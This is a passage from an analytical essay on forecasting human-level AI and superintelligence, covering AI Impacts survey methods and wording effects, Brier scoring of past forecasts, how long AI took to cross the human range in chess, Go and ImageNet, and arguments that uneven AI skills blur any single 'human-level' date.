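The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which put full automation 122 years away, though Grace and colleagues now give 2136 for the same survey. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates given here for that round come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

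These are large samples, but most of the people invited didn't answer. In 2016, 21% of the 1,634 authors contacted took part. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and 10% replied. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

The way AI Impacts combines the answers also matters. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to the three points (a gamma distribution) and then averages everyone's curves:

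F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

- t is a year.
- F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the event has happened by year t, F₂(t) is the second's, and so on.
- n is the number of respondents.
- F(t) is the combined forecast, and the headline date is the year in which it reaches 50%.

The date when the average forecast reaches 50% can depend heavily on a few respondents. Suppose four out of ten are sure that full automation will come by 2050, and the other six are sure that it won't come before 2150. The average probability stays at 40% for a century and reaches 50% only after 2150. If one of the six joins the four, it reaches 50% by 2050. Real answers are much more spread out, but the same effect may be part of why the full-automation date shifted by 48 years between 2022 and 2023.

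In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) fitted the same kind of curve to a 2019 survey. They mention another problem, which is that a gamma distribution always gets to 100% eventually, so it misrepresents anyone who thinks the event may never happen.

### What could explain the gap

Grace and her co-authors say they don't know why the two dates are so far apart. They point out that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". But this could explain the 69-year gap only if many respondents expected a disaster that would hold AI back for generations.

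The order of the questions is a more likely explanation for the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case they can is likely to give a later date. Another result from the 2023 survey fits this explanation. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and extending that progress forwards gave a median of 19 more years. That is close to the 24 years they gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation. So the answer about occupations seems to be the one out of line with how these researchers see their field.

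In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more reasons. One was that "occupations" may have made people think of physical work, while "tasks" didn't. But many of the occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last were desk jobs, which counts against this. Computer and mathematical jobs were the largest group, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, and management got 49.

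Or people may have answered about adoption even though the question told them not to. That is an easy mistake to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes the full-automation date as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the question excludes deployment. (Language models drafted most of that review, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.) Still, 69 years is a very long time for adoption. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that it will take less than ten years to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. That is one person's guess about a smaller change, but it would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for adoption to explain the 69 years.

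Taken at face value, the two dates strangely imply that machines would do every task, including AI research, better and more cheaply than people from 2047, yet some human job would remain until 2116. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expect the world to stay normal for two generations while machines do AI research. More likely, they never compared the two answers. The survey often gave different versions of a question to different people, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean anyone contradicted themselves.

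AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two questions and reporting a range, with a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations can be automated by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range is more honest than a single year, but the 55 years between those dates reflect both the questions' wording and uncertainty about AI, and a reader can't separate the two.

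### Definitions that people don't react to

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked about an easier target than the 2016 definition and got a slightly later date. They asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than every task, better than the median person paid to do them. The date for even odds was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 definition analysed in the same way. If respondents read definitions closely, the easier target should have had the earlier date.

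An earlier survey had found that forecasts depend heavily on the threshold. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and that within 50 years it could do 99%.

The two surveys had different samples, so we shouldn't make too much of the comparison. But their questionnaires also differed in a way that may matter. The 2018 questionnaire included both thresholds, so respondents who had just given a date for 90% could see that 99% ought to take longer. Zhang's respondents saw only one definition, and may have given a date for a rough idea of "AI about as good as people", whatever the exact wording.

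If so, loosening the definition by a tenth of all tasks moved the forecast two years in the wrong direction, while changing "tasks" to "occupations", which should hardly matter, moved it by at least 56 years. Precise wording lets a judge score the forecast later, but it doesn't ensure that the forecaster had the same event in mind.

Even with the definition fixed, the answers AI Impacts gets depend on how it asks the question. It gives half its respondents a probability and asks for the year, and gives the other half a year and asks for the probability. In 2023 the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group within 34. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so AI Impacts weights them equally.

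### How the task forecasts are doing

The surveys also ask about specified tasks, which should be the strong point of human-level targets. In 2023 there were 39. Respondents had to say when each would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. They gave at least even odds within ten years to all but six:

| Task | Years until even odds, from 2023 |
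|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

The last of these may already have failed. One of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) mentions that an AI-generated solution was announced in September 2026. If the proof holds up, AI did in three years what respondents expected to take 27, but mathematicians sometimes take years to be sure that a proof is correct.

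Other forecasts have slipped. Of the 18 tasks in both the 2016 survey and the later ones, 15 had later dates by 2022 and 2023. Sometimes a later date is unavoidable, since a task expected in 2021 but still not achieved in 2022 needs a new one. The dates for automating the work of surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers were also later than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers was earlier. Second Thoughts described a similar pattern, in which AI has done well on exams sooner than expected but has taken longer than expected to drive on public roads.

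AI Impacts kept every task on the list whether or not it thought a machine had already done it, so some respondents may have given a future date for something that already existed, either because they hadn't heard of it or because they didn't think it met the task's wording. A later date therefore doesn't prove that AI failed at the task. Because there is no official judge of whether each of the 39 tasks has been done, even the record on well-specified tasks is partly a matter of opinion.

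Changes in the task forecasts also bear little relation to changes in the HLMI forecasts. Between 2016 and 2019, the dates for several milestones moved much earlier. The date for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list, for example, went from 2059 to 2034. The date for HLMI barely changed over the same period. Among the 49 people who answered both surveys it moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people that could easily be chance. Between 2016 and 2023, the dates for most tasks moved later, while the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier.

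A forecaster who saw milestones as steps towards HLMI would normally move both dates in the same direction. Perhaps respondents thought these tasks had become less informative, because language models turned out to be good at other things. It seems at least as likely that they don't work out one date from the other. The second of the five questions for a target was whether it connects to something measurable today. In principle HLMI connects to all these tasks, but respondents don't appear to use the connection.

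### A forecast that failed, and its score

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the probability of events happening by given dates. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, by 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems.

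Written as a formula, the Brier score from the last section is:

B = ((p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) / n

- p₁ is the probability given to the first event.
- o₁ is 1 if that event happened and 0 if it didn't.
- n is the number of forecasts.
- B runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which means being certain and wrong every time.

On this one question, the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If no AI had won gold, both groups would have scored under 0.01.

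The superforecasters also did poorly on three other AI benchmarks in the tournament. Across all four questions, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and the AI experts gave 24.6%. One miss wouldn't show that someone is a bad forecaster, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in every 43 times. The four results aren't independent, because the same burst of progress in language models affected all of them, but together they are still good evidence that both groups expected AI to improve too slowly.

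That is the strongest support for premise 4 in the record so far. The target had a date and a probability, so the error can be measured, and anyone forecasting mathematics today can correct for it. By contrast, nobody could tell whether the 1964 prediction of "high-IQ machines" was wrong.

The Institute also checked whether people who did well on the near-term questions had different views about the long-term risks of AI, and found no clear relationship. So we can't use these scores, which measure accuracy about 2025, to decide whom to believe about 2050 or 2100, as many people want to do with a forecasting record.

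A prediction of HLMI by 2047 may take two decades to check, but shorter-range questions give results sooner. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people about markers of AI progress during 2025, including the best score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The survey ran from the end of November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, which let Dean and Lifland compare forecasts from before and after. They planned to score every question at the end of the year, so respondents learned how well they had done within about 13 months.

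### Forecasts for general targets

The Institute uses a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and others to forecast events that no benchmark measures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this group, which answers monthly surveys. For some questions, a panel's later opinion decides the outcome, as described in the first section.

That method is easy to misread. The Institute's report first presented one result as a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the Institute changed the wording after a reader objected. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if they expect that share of the panel to call it rapid. Another could give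 the same answer because they think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will agree on it.

The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, has the same feature. AGI here means AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Strictly, the experts were forecasting when most panelists will agree that such an AI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100.

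Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question has much more concrete criteria, and its forecast date has been oddly stable. In October 2022, forecasters gave even odds of such a system by 2028. Four years later, the median was September 2027. The forecast moved by only about a year, even though AI won its mathematics gold medal and surpassed one benchmark after another in that time. Part of the reason may be that forecasters have to guess whether anyone will bother to run the question's outdated tests on a new model, which depends little on how fast AI progresses.

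Over a longer period, Sarma and colleagues report, Metaculus's estimates for the weak and strong versions of AGI went from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. They find the same movement in surveys and in models based on computing power, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. It does to some extent, but the methods aren't very independent, because the people who answer surveys, make predictions on Metaculus and build models all use the same chatbots and read each other's forecasts.

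A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because if they could, they would revise now. AI Impacts' HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in 2023 and another five in 2024. Two moves in the same direction could reflect two rounds of surprising news, and the launch of ChatGPT was a surprise. Forecasts have also moved later. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on human-level AI since 1972 and found that from 2016 the typical date moved from between 2035 and 2050 to between 2040 and 2070.

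### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Put side by side, these forecasts cover 71 years:

| Target | Even odds by | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's "weakly general AI" | 2027 | Metaculus, October 2026 |
| AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Astral Codex Ten |
| HLMI (every task) | 2042 | AI Impacts' 2024 survey |
| AGI above the 90th-percentile professional | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute's panel |
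| Full automation of labour | 2098 | AI Impacts' 2024 survey |

Different definitions don't fully explain why these forecasts differ. The easiest target does have the earliest date. But the date for HLMI is eight years earlier than the date for the panel's AGI, even though HLMI is harder in at least two respects, since it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. The two groups expect different rates of progress, or answered in different years, or both.

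RAND's review similarly concludes that definitions explain some of the disagreement but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition. Survey results support this. In 2023, individual forecasts for HLMI ranged very widely even though all were for the same event, and respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected it 11 years sooner than the rest. Many respondents didn't realise how much they disagreed. When asked how far their own view of the timing was from a typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much".

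The share of disagreement that comes from definitions can't be reduced to a single figure. Changing the definition moved the forecast date by two years in Zhang's survey and by 104 years in AI Impacts' 2022 round. Comparing two forecasts therefore requires a clear definition, but people who agreed on one would still be decades apart. Only outcomes could show whose forecasts to trust, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts first among the field's weaknesses.

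The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which will soon provide a small test. If HLMI doesn't arrive by then, the forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01, but so would a 10% forecast chosen at random. It would take many such forecasts to learn anything about the forecasters' skill.

### Superintelligence as an interval

In most surveys that forecast superintelligence, respondents first estimate when a human-level event will happen and then how long superintelligence would take to follow, rather than estimating the date of superintelligence directly.

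Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by some time between 2040 and 2050. Asked to assume that HLMI exists, they gave a median estimate of a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and a 75% chance within 30. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and 72 came from a conference on AGI, whose attendees might be expected to think that AGI is coming soon.

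AI Impacts asked a broader group almost the same question. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The two-year figures match despite the different samples, but this may be partly because people like round numbers and 10% is a natural way to say "probably not".

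To get a date for superintelligence from such answers, a forecaster has to combine the two parts:

P(S by t) = sum over every year h up to t of P(H in h) × P(D ≤ t − h)

- S is the arrival of superintelligence, and H is the arrival of HLMI.
- t is the year we want a probability for, and h is a year in which HLMI might arrive.
- D is the time from HLMI to superintelligence.

The formula assumes that D doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. The 2023 answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, so the chance of superintelligence by 2077 is at least 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If we instead treat full automation as the human-level event, since the two are supposed to be nearly the same, the date for that 30% moves to 2146, because the full 69-year effect of the wording carries over to superintelligence.

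Survey designers evidently find it easier to ask about human-level AI first, which gives some support to the claim that it is the better target. However, the forecast date for human-level AI moves by decades when the question is reworded, which weakens the argument that the date is reliable because it is well defined. The interval between human-level AI and superintelligence might also be easier to forecast. A person could have no idea when human-level AI will arrive and still have good reasons to think that superintelligence would follow within five years, for instance because the same machines would be doing AI research.

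The AI Futures Project builds its models in a similar way. They start from an automated coder, a system that can take over programming at an AI company, and estimate how long each later stage takes until superintelligence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That forecast can be checked soon if people can agree on what would count as an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts' surveys describe it as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. By that definition, it might not be certain until 2032 that an explosion had begun in 2027.

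In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers directly when AGI and superintelligence would arrive, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report from Playtech. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and superintelligence as one considerably better than the best experts across a wide range of fields. About 22% said AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. About 6% said superintelligence already exists.

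This AGI target does poorly on the clairvoyance test, because these researchers can all use the same models and still disagree about whether the event has happened. They agree much more about superintelligence, which all but about six of them say isn't here yet, but that is probably because it is further away rather than better defined. Nobody argued in 1990 about whether AGI existed either. Researchers are likely to have the same arguments about what counts as "considerably better than the best experts" once systems get close to that level.

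The disagreement about AGI also prevents anyone from scoring the interval forecasts, because people would first have to agree on when human-level AI arrived. For the researchers who think AGI already exists, the two years have started and the 10% forecast comes due by October 2028 at the latest, while for the rest the two years haven't started. No forecast of superintelligence, whether as a date or as an interval, has been scored so far.

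## Whether AI passes through a human level at all

Loose wording may partly explain why AI researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. But AI could also develop without ever being at a human level. In that case, a forecast of when it will reach that level doesn't refer to any one moment, however carefully it is worded.

### Skills that arrive at different times

According to this argument, AI's skills start at different levels and improve at different rates. A system isn't human-level until it has all the skills that people have, and by the time it gains the last one, it will be far better than people at most of the others.

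Grace pointed out in 2015 that a "human-level" AI built that year would have been much better than people at arithmetic, because computers already were. AI Impacts thinks the first machine to match people at every skill may seem "very super-human" rather than human-level.

Suppose an AI system has five skills, people score 100 on each, and the system gains 10 points a year on all of them:

| Year | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C | Skill D | Skill E |
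|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 140 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 6 | 160 | 140 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| 8 | 180 | 160 | 140 | 120 | 100 |

The last skill reaches 100 after eight years, when the others are at 180, 160, 140 and 120. The system's average score reaches 100 after only four years, but the system doesn't resemble a person then or in any of the other years. At four years, it is well above people at two skills and well below them at two others.

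The general formula is:

T = the largest value of (100 − sᵢ) / rᵢ

- sᵢ is the system's starting score on skill i.
- rᵢ is the number of points it gains on that skill each year.
- T is the number of years until it matches people at every skill.

For skill E, this is 80 divided by 10, or eight years. Only the slowest skill affects T. If the other four improved twice as fast, human-level AI would still arrive in year eight, but those four would be at 260, 240, 220 and 200 by then. Rapid progress in them doesn't help a forecaster predict the date unless it is also evidence about skill E.

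The argument fails if the weakest skills improve fastest. If the five skills gained 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points a year, they would all reach 100 together in year eight, and AI would pass through a human level. That could happen if developers worked mainly on weaknesses and left strengths alone, but so far they haven't. For example, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on the ten-ability test in *A Definition of AGI* and zero for storing long-term memories.

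AI Impacts considers a looser meaning, "competitive with a human", which would let a system have some superhuman talents and lack some human skills. In the example, this might describe year four. But AI Impacts says people don't usually use "human-level" this way, probably because this meaning is hard to define meaningfully. Someone would have to decide how much skill at A makes up for a lack of skill at E.

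In 2016, Muehlhauser applied the same reasoning to his definition of HLMI, which covers 95% of occupations. Whatever the threshold, he expected that when a machine reached human level in the last required occupation, it would already be vastly superhuman at many or most others. He therefore thought AI would seem to "woosh" past most milestones of this kind.

Muehlhauser made an exception for cases where the abilities most relevant to AI self-improvement are the last to reach human level. If skill B in the example is AI research, it reaches 100 in year two, and the system might then speed up its own progress on everything else and pass the remaining milestones quickly. If AI research is skill E, the system can't do this until year eight, when it has already passed the other milestones at an ordinary pace. He added that very fast progress could still follow.

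### A train that doesn't stop

Bostrom objects instead that progress won't slow down near human level, comparing it to a train that "doesn't stop at Humanville Station". The Future of Life Institute's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are* quotes a talk in which he imagined AI taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a chimpanzee, more years to reach that of a "village idiot", and then only moments to pass Ed Witten, a leading physicist.

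If AI's skills were perfectly even, AI would pass through a human-level stage, but the stage could be short. Suppose five skills all start at 20 and gain 10 points a year, so that they reach the human average of 100 together. The length of the stage then depends on how much people differ. If the weakest people score 95 and the best score 105, AI crosses the whole human range in a year. If people range from 50 to 150, it takes ten years.

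Skills can also be uneven when progress is slow. If every skill in the table gained one point a year instead of ten, human-level AI would take 80 years, and the system would still be far above people at four skills by then. In Bostrom's image, intelligence is a single track, whereas the argument from uneven skills is that there are many. Both views could be right if AI moves along each track separately and doesn't stop at the human level on any of them.

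### How long AI took to cross the human range

Several studies have measured how long AI took to get from weak to excellent human performance at a particular task. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asked how long the step from an ordinary person to Einstein would take. She found that a common argument for a quick step, based on brain size, doesn't work in a straightforward way. AI Impacts later collected these dates:

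| Task | Weak human level | Above the best human measured | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The chess figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which uses Elo ratings. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest rating any person had reached was 2,882. A program from 1957 apparently played at about 800. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2,902.

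The best chess program had a rating of 3,558 by July 2020, a gain of about 47 points a year after 2006, compared with 43 a year before. These rates are rough, because AI Impacts could not find the original source for the 1957 rating, and ratings from games between computers may not be comparable with human ones. But they suggest that Bostrom was right that progress would not slow down at the human level. At least for chess, he was wrong that the human range is narrow. The best player is rated 2,082 points above a beginner, which gives odds of about 160,000 to one, and programs took half a century to close that gap.

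Go seems to support both sides, since programs took decades to cross the whole human range but less than a year to go from professional level to champion level. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) found that programs were better than beginners by 1987 and surpassed the best players in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs went from never having won a professional game to beating an 18-time world champion 4–1 in about six months. A forecaster who asked about "human-level Go" would have needed to say which players they meant.

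For image recognition, the human range is narrow partly because of how AI Impacts measured it. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people, made up of staff and a few friends, tried the task. Their median error rate was 19%. The upper end of the range was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two people who had practised. Programs' error rates fell from 15.3% in 2012 to about 4.5% in 2015.

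The dates rest on so few people that they could easily change. The five beginners' error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, so the 2012 program beat the weakest of them but not the strongest. Chess has had centuries of serious competition, but nobody labels ImageNet pictures competitively, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well a talented person could do with long training. If millions of people had studied ImageNet from childhood, the best of them might have stayed ahead of programs for longer.

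Other tasks fall in between. AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. For some tasks, nobody can calculate a crossing time. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by an AI Impacts prompt, began as an attempt to calculate such times but changed course, partly because developers had tested some programs only against experts. Without results from weaker players, we can't tell when a program entered the human range.

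More recent crossings may be faster. On the ten-ability test, the mathematics score rose from 4 out of 10 for GPT-4 in 2023 to full marks for GPT-5 in 2025. This is only one test, and because it has a maximum score, it can't show how far above people a model is. Still, the quick rise fits with a change in how AI is developed. Chess programs crossed much of the human range on computers that were extremely slow by today's standards, while companies now spend heavily on improving many skills at once.

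The time AI takes to cross the human range limits how much the choice of reference group can change a forecast date. If AI goes from the weakest to the best human performance in three years, choosing experts instead of beginners moves the date by at most three years. In chess, the same choice moves it from 1957 to 2006. Bostrom's objection therefore partly helps the case for human-level targets, because if AI does pass quickly through the human range, the choice of reference group hardly matters. Unevenness doesn't help in this way, because AI would still reach human level at different dates for different skills, even if it crossed each range quickly.

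### Opposite verdicts on the same systems

Because AI's abilities are uneven, people who know the same facts can also reach opposite conclusions about whether human-level AI is here, depending on whether they focus mainly on what it can't do or on what it can. In 2025, *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 57 of the 100 points needed for AGI. A few months later, Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, wrote that people were arguably no longer the most intelligent thing on the planet. He cited AI's gold medals in mathematics, its solutions to open problems and its top marks in graduate classes, none of which most people could match, but acknowledged that people still did some kinds of thinking better.

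Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI even earlier. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he thinks we got AGI "when we started to have language". He and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely string sentences together.

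On this view, AGI doesn't have to be at human level, so uneven skills don't disqualify a system. But AGI is then a poor target for most plans, because under this definition it arrived without replacing many workers. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, likewise told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". He had tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that it was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less reading and computing power to learn.

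Astra's release on 3 September 2026 led to a public argument about whether it was AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people would probably look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as when AGI was created. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials. Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived.

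Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. Those criteria are a proposal rather than an accepted standard, so they can't settle the argument, but unlike Huang's announcement, they make it possible to say what Astra lacks.

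Business Standard lists some of the test results that make the argument hard to resolve:

| Test | What it measures | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploiting software flaws | 100% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automating a workflow with many steps | 41.4% |

These percentages show that Astra is much more reliable at some kinds of work than at others. They aren't comparisons with people, and the tests differ in difficulty, so a score of 41.4% could still be above what most office workers would get. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games also have limited relevance, and they depend heavily on the harness. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. The ARC Prize Foundation said this was not proof of AGI, because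 its games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes a good description of the unevenness from Bostrom: using current AI is like working with a brilliant, very well-educated recruit who is always on their first day at work. An employer could consider such a recruit better than most of the staff or unable to do the job, depending on how much the job relies on learning from experience.

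### No single ladder

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology and business at the University of Sydney, think it is a mistake to ask whether people or machines are ahead. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026), they respond to Altman's remark in July 2026 that we are now "in the singularity", a point at which machines surpass people and improve themselves faster than anyone can follow. They reject the idea that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale. AI is vastly better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. They think we imagine machines catching up with us because they talk like us.

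The philosopher Tim Crane also argues, in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), that the idea of "intelligence" is problematic and that arguments about it hide other arguments we should be having.

Even without a single ladder, we can sometimes say whether an AI system is better than a person overall. In year four of the example, the system scores 140, 120, 100, 80 and 60. Whether it is better overall depends on how much weight each skill gets, and someone who cares mostly about skill E will say no. In year eight, it scores at least 100 on all five, so it ranks at least as high as a person however the skills are weighted. Riemer and Peter's point therefore applies to the period in between, which could be long, but it doesn't rule out AI eventually being at least as good as people at everything.

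### In the cloud and above it

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers at the bottom talk about being inside the cloud and then above it. As they climb, a haze gradually thickens until they can see only eight metres ahead, then thins again. They can't agree on when they entered the cloud, but they were certainly in it at some point, and later they all agree that they are above it. The idea of the cloud was still useful, because it had led them to bring ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view.

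Ord compares AGI, or human-level intelligence, to a cloud, with superintelligence above it. Both ideas are useful from a distance but much less useful close up. In early 2026, he thought it was already getting "a bit misty". A piece in *Nature* that February had argued that the best current AI should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but agreed that the matter was debatable. Bostrom similarly told TRT World that differences between definitions of AGI didn't matter much when it was far away, but that the details become relevant as it gets closer.

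In this comparison, human-level AI is a period rather than a moment. In the five-skill example, the system enters the cloud in year zero, when one skill has reached 100, and leaves it after year eight. But AGI is harder to define than being in a cloud. The hikers could measure visibility in metres and agree in advance that anything under 50 counts as being in the cloud. An AI system has a different level of ability in each skill, so its observers would have to agree on which skills to measure as well as on a threshold.

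It also gives superintelligence an advantage over human-level AI as a target. The hikers disagree in the haze but agree once they are well above it. If AI is similar, people might find it easier to recognise a superintelligence far beyond human ability than the arrival of AGI. That would count against premise 3, although it wouldn't help anyone name the year in which AI left the cloud.

### What forecasters can still ask

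AI Impacts deals with uneven skills by talking about AI that is at least as good as a person. AI reaches this definite threshold when the last skill on a list reaches human level, though by then it may be far above human level at the others. A forecaster needs only the list and a human baseline for each skill, and doesn't have to weigh the skills against each other.

The disadvantage is that a single slow skill can delay the date. If a list has 20 skills and each has a 95% chance of reaching human level by 2040, the chance that all 20 do is only 36% if they are independent. They probably aren't, because a better model tends to improve at many skills together. But the date still depends on the hardest skill, which may be one that nobody knows how to measure. The date may also come too late for planners, since a system could have most of its effects in year four or six.

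Forecasters can also give a range of dates. Ord recommends this in general because he thinks a single year misleads people. He cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of AI reaching that level by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord says that if people heard only "four years", they would take it to mean between three and five.

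Kokotajlo's range reflects uncertainty about when one event will happen, but uneven skills would call for a range even if forecasters knew the future perfectly. In the example, such forecasters would report that the system matches people at three of the five skills in year four, at four in year six and at all five in year eight. These three dates are more informative than a single date for "human-level AI", and an employer or a government can use whichever one matters to it. A full forecast would also put an interval around each date to show the uncertainty about timing.

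The most important reply is that uneven abilities are a problem for a single general threshold, but not for thresholds on individual tasks. People can keep arguing about whether Astra has human-level intelligence, but a program's chess rating passed the highest human rating in 2006. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* suggests identifying the particular abilities that matter, because "human-level" becomes a worse proxy for them as AI gets closer to having them. Jobs fall between general intelligence and single tasks. AI research, for example, combines coding, judgement and planning, so a system could be far better than people at one part and worse at another. A job requires fewer skills than general intelligence does, but a machine still can't do the whole job until it has the last of them.

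### The same problem for superintelligence

Superintelligence requires AI to be far above people at virtually everything, so the skills that improve slowly delay it too. If "far above" means a score of 150, the system in the original example reaches that level on all five skills in year 13. If "virtually everything" allows one exception, the system becomes superintelligent in year 11.

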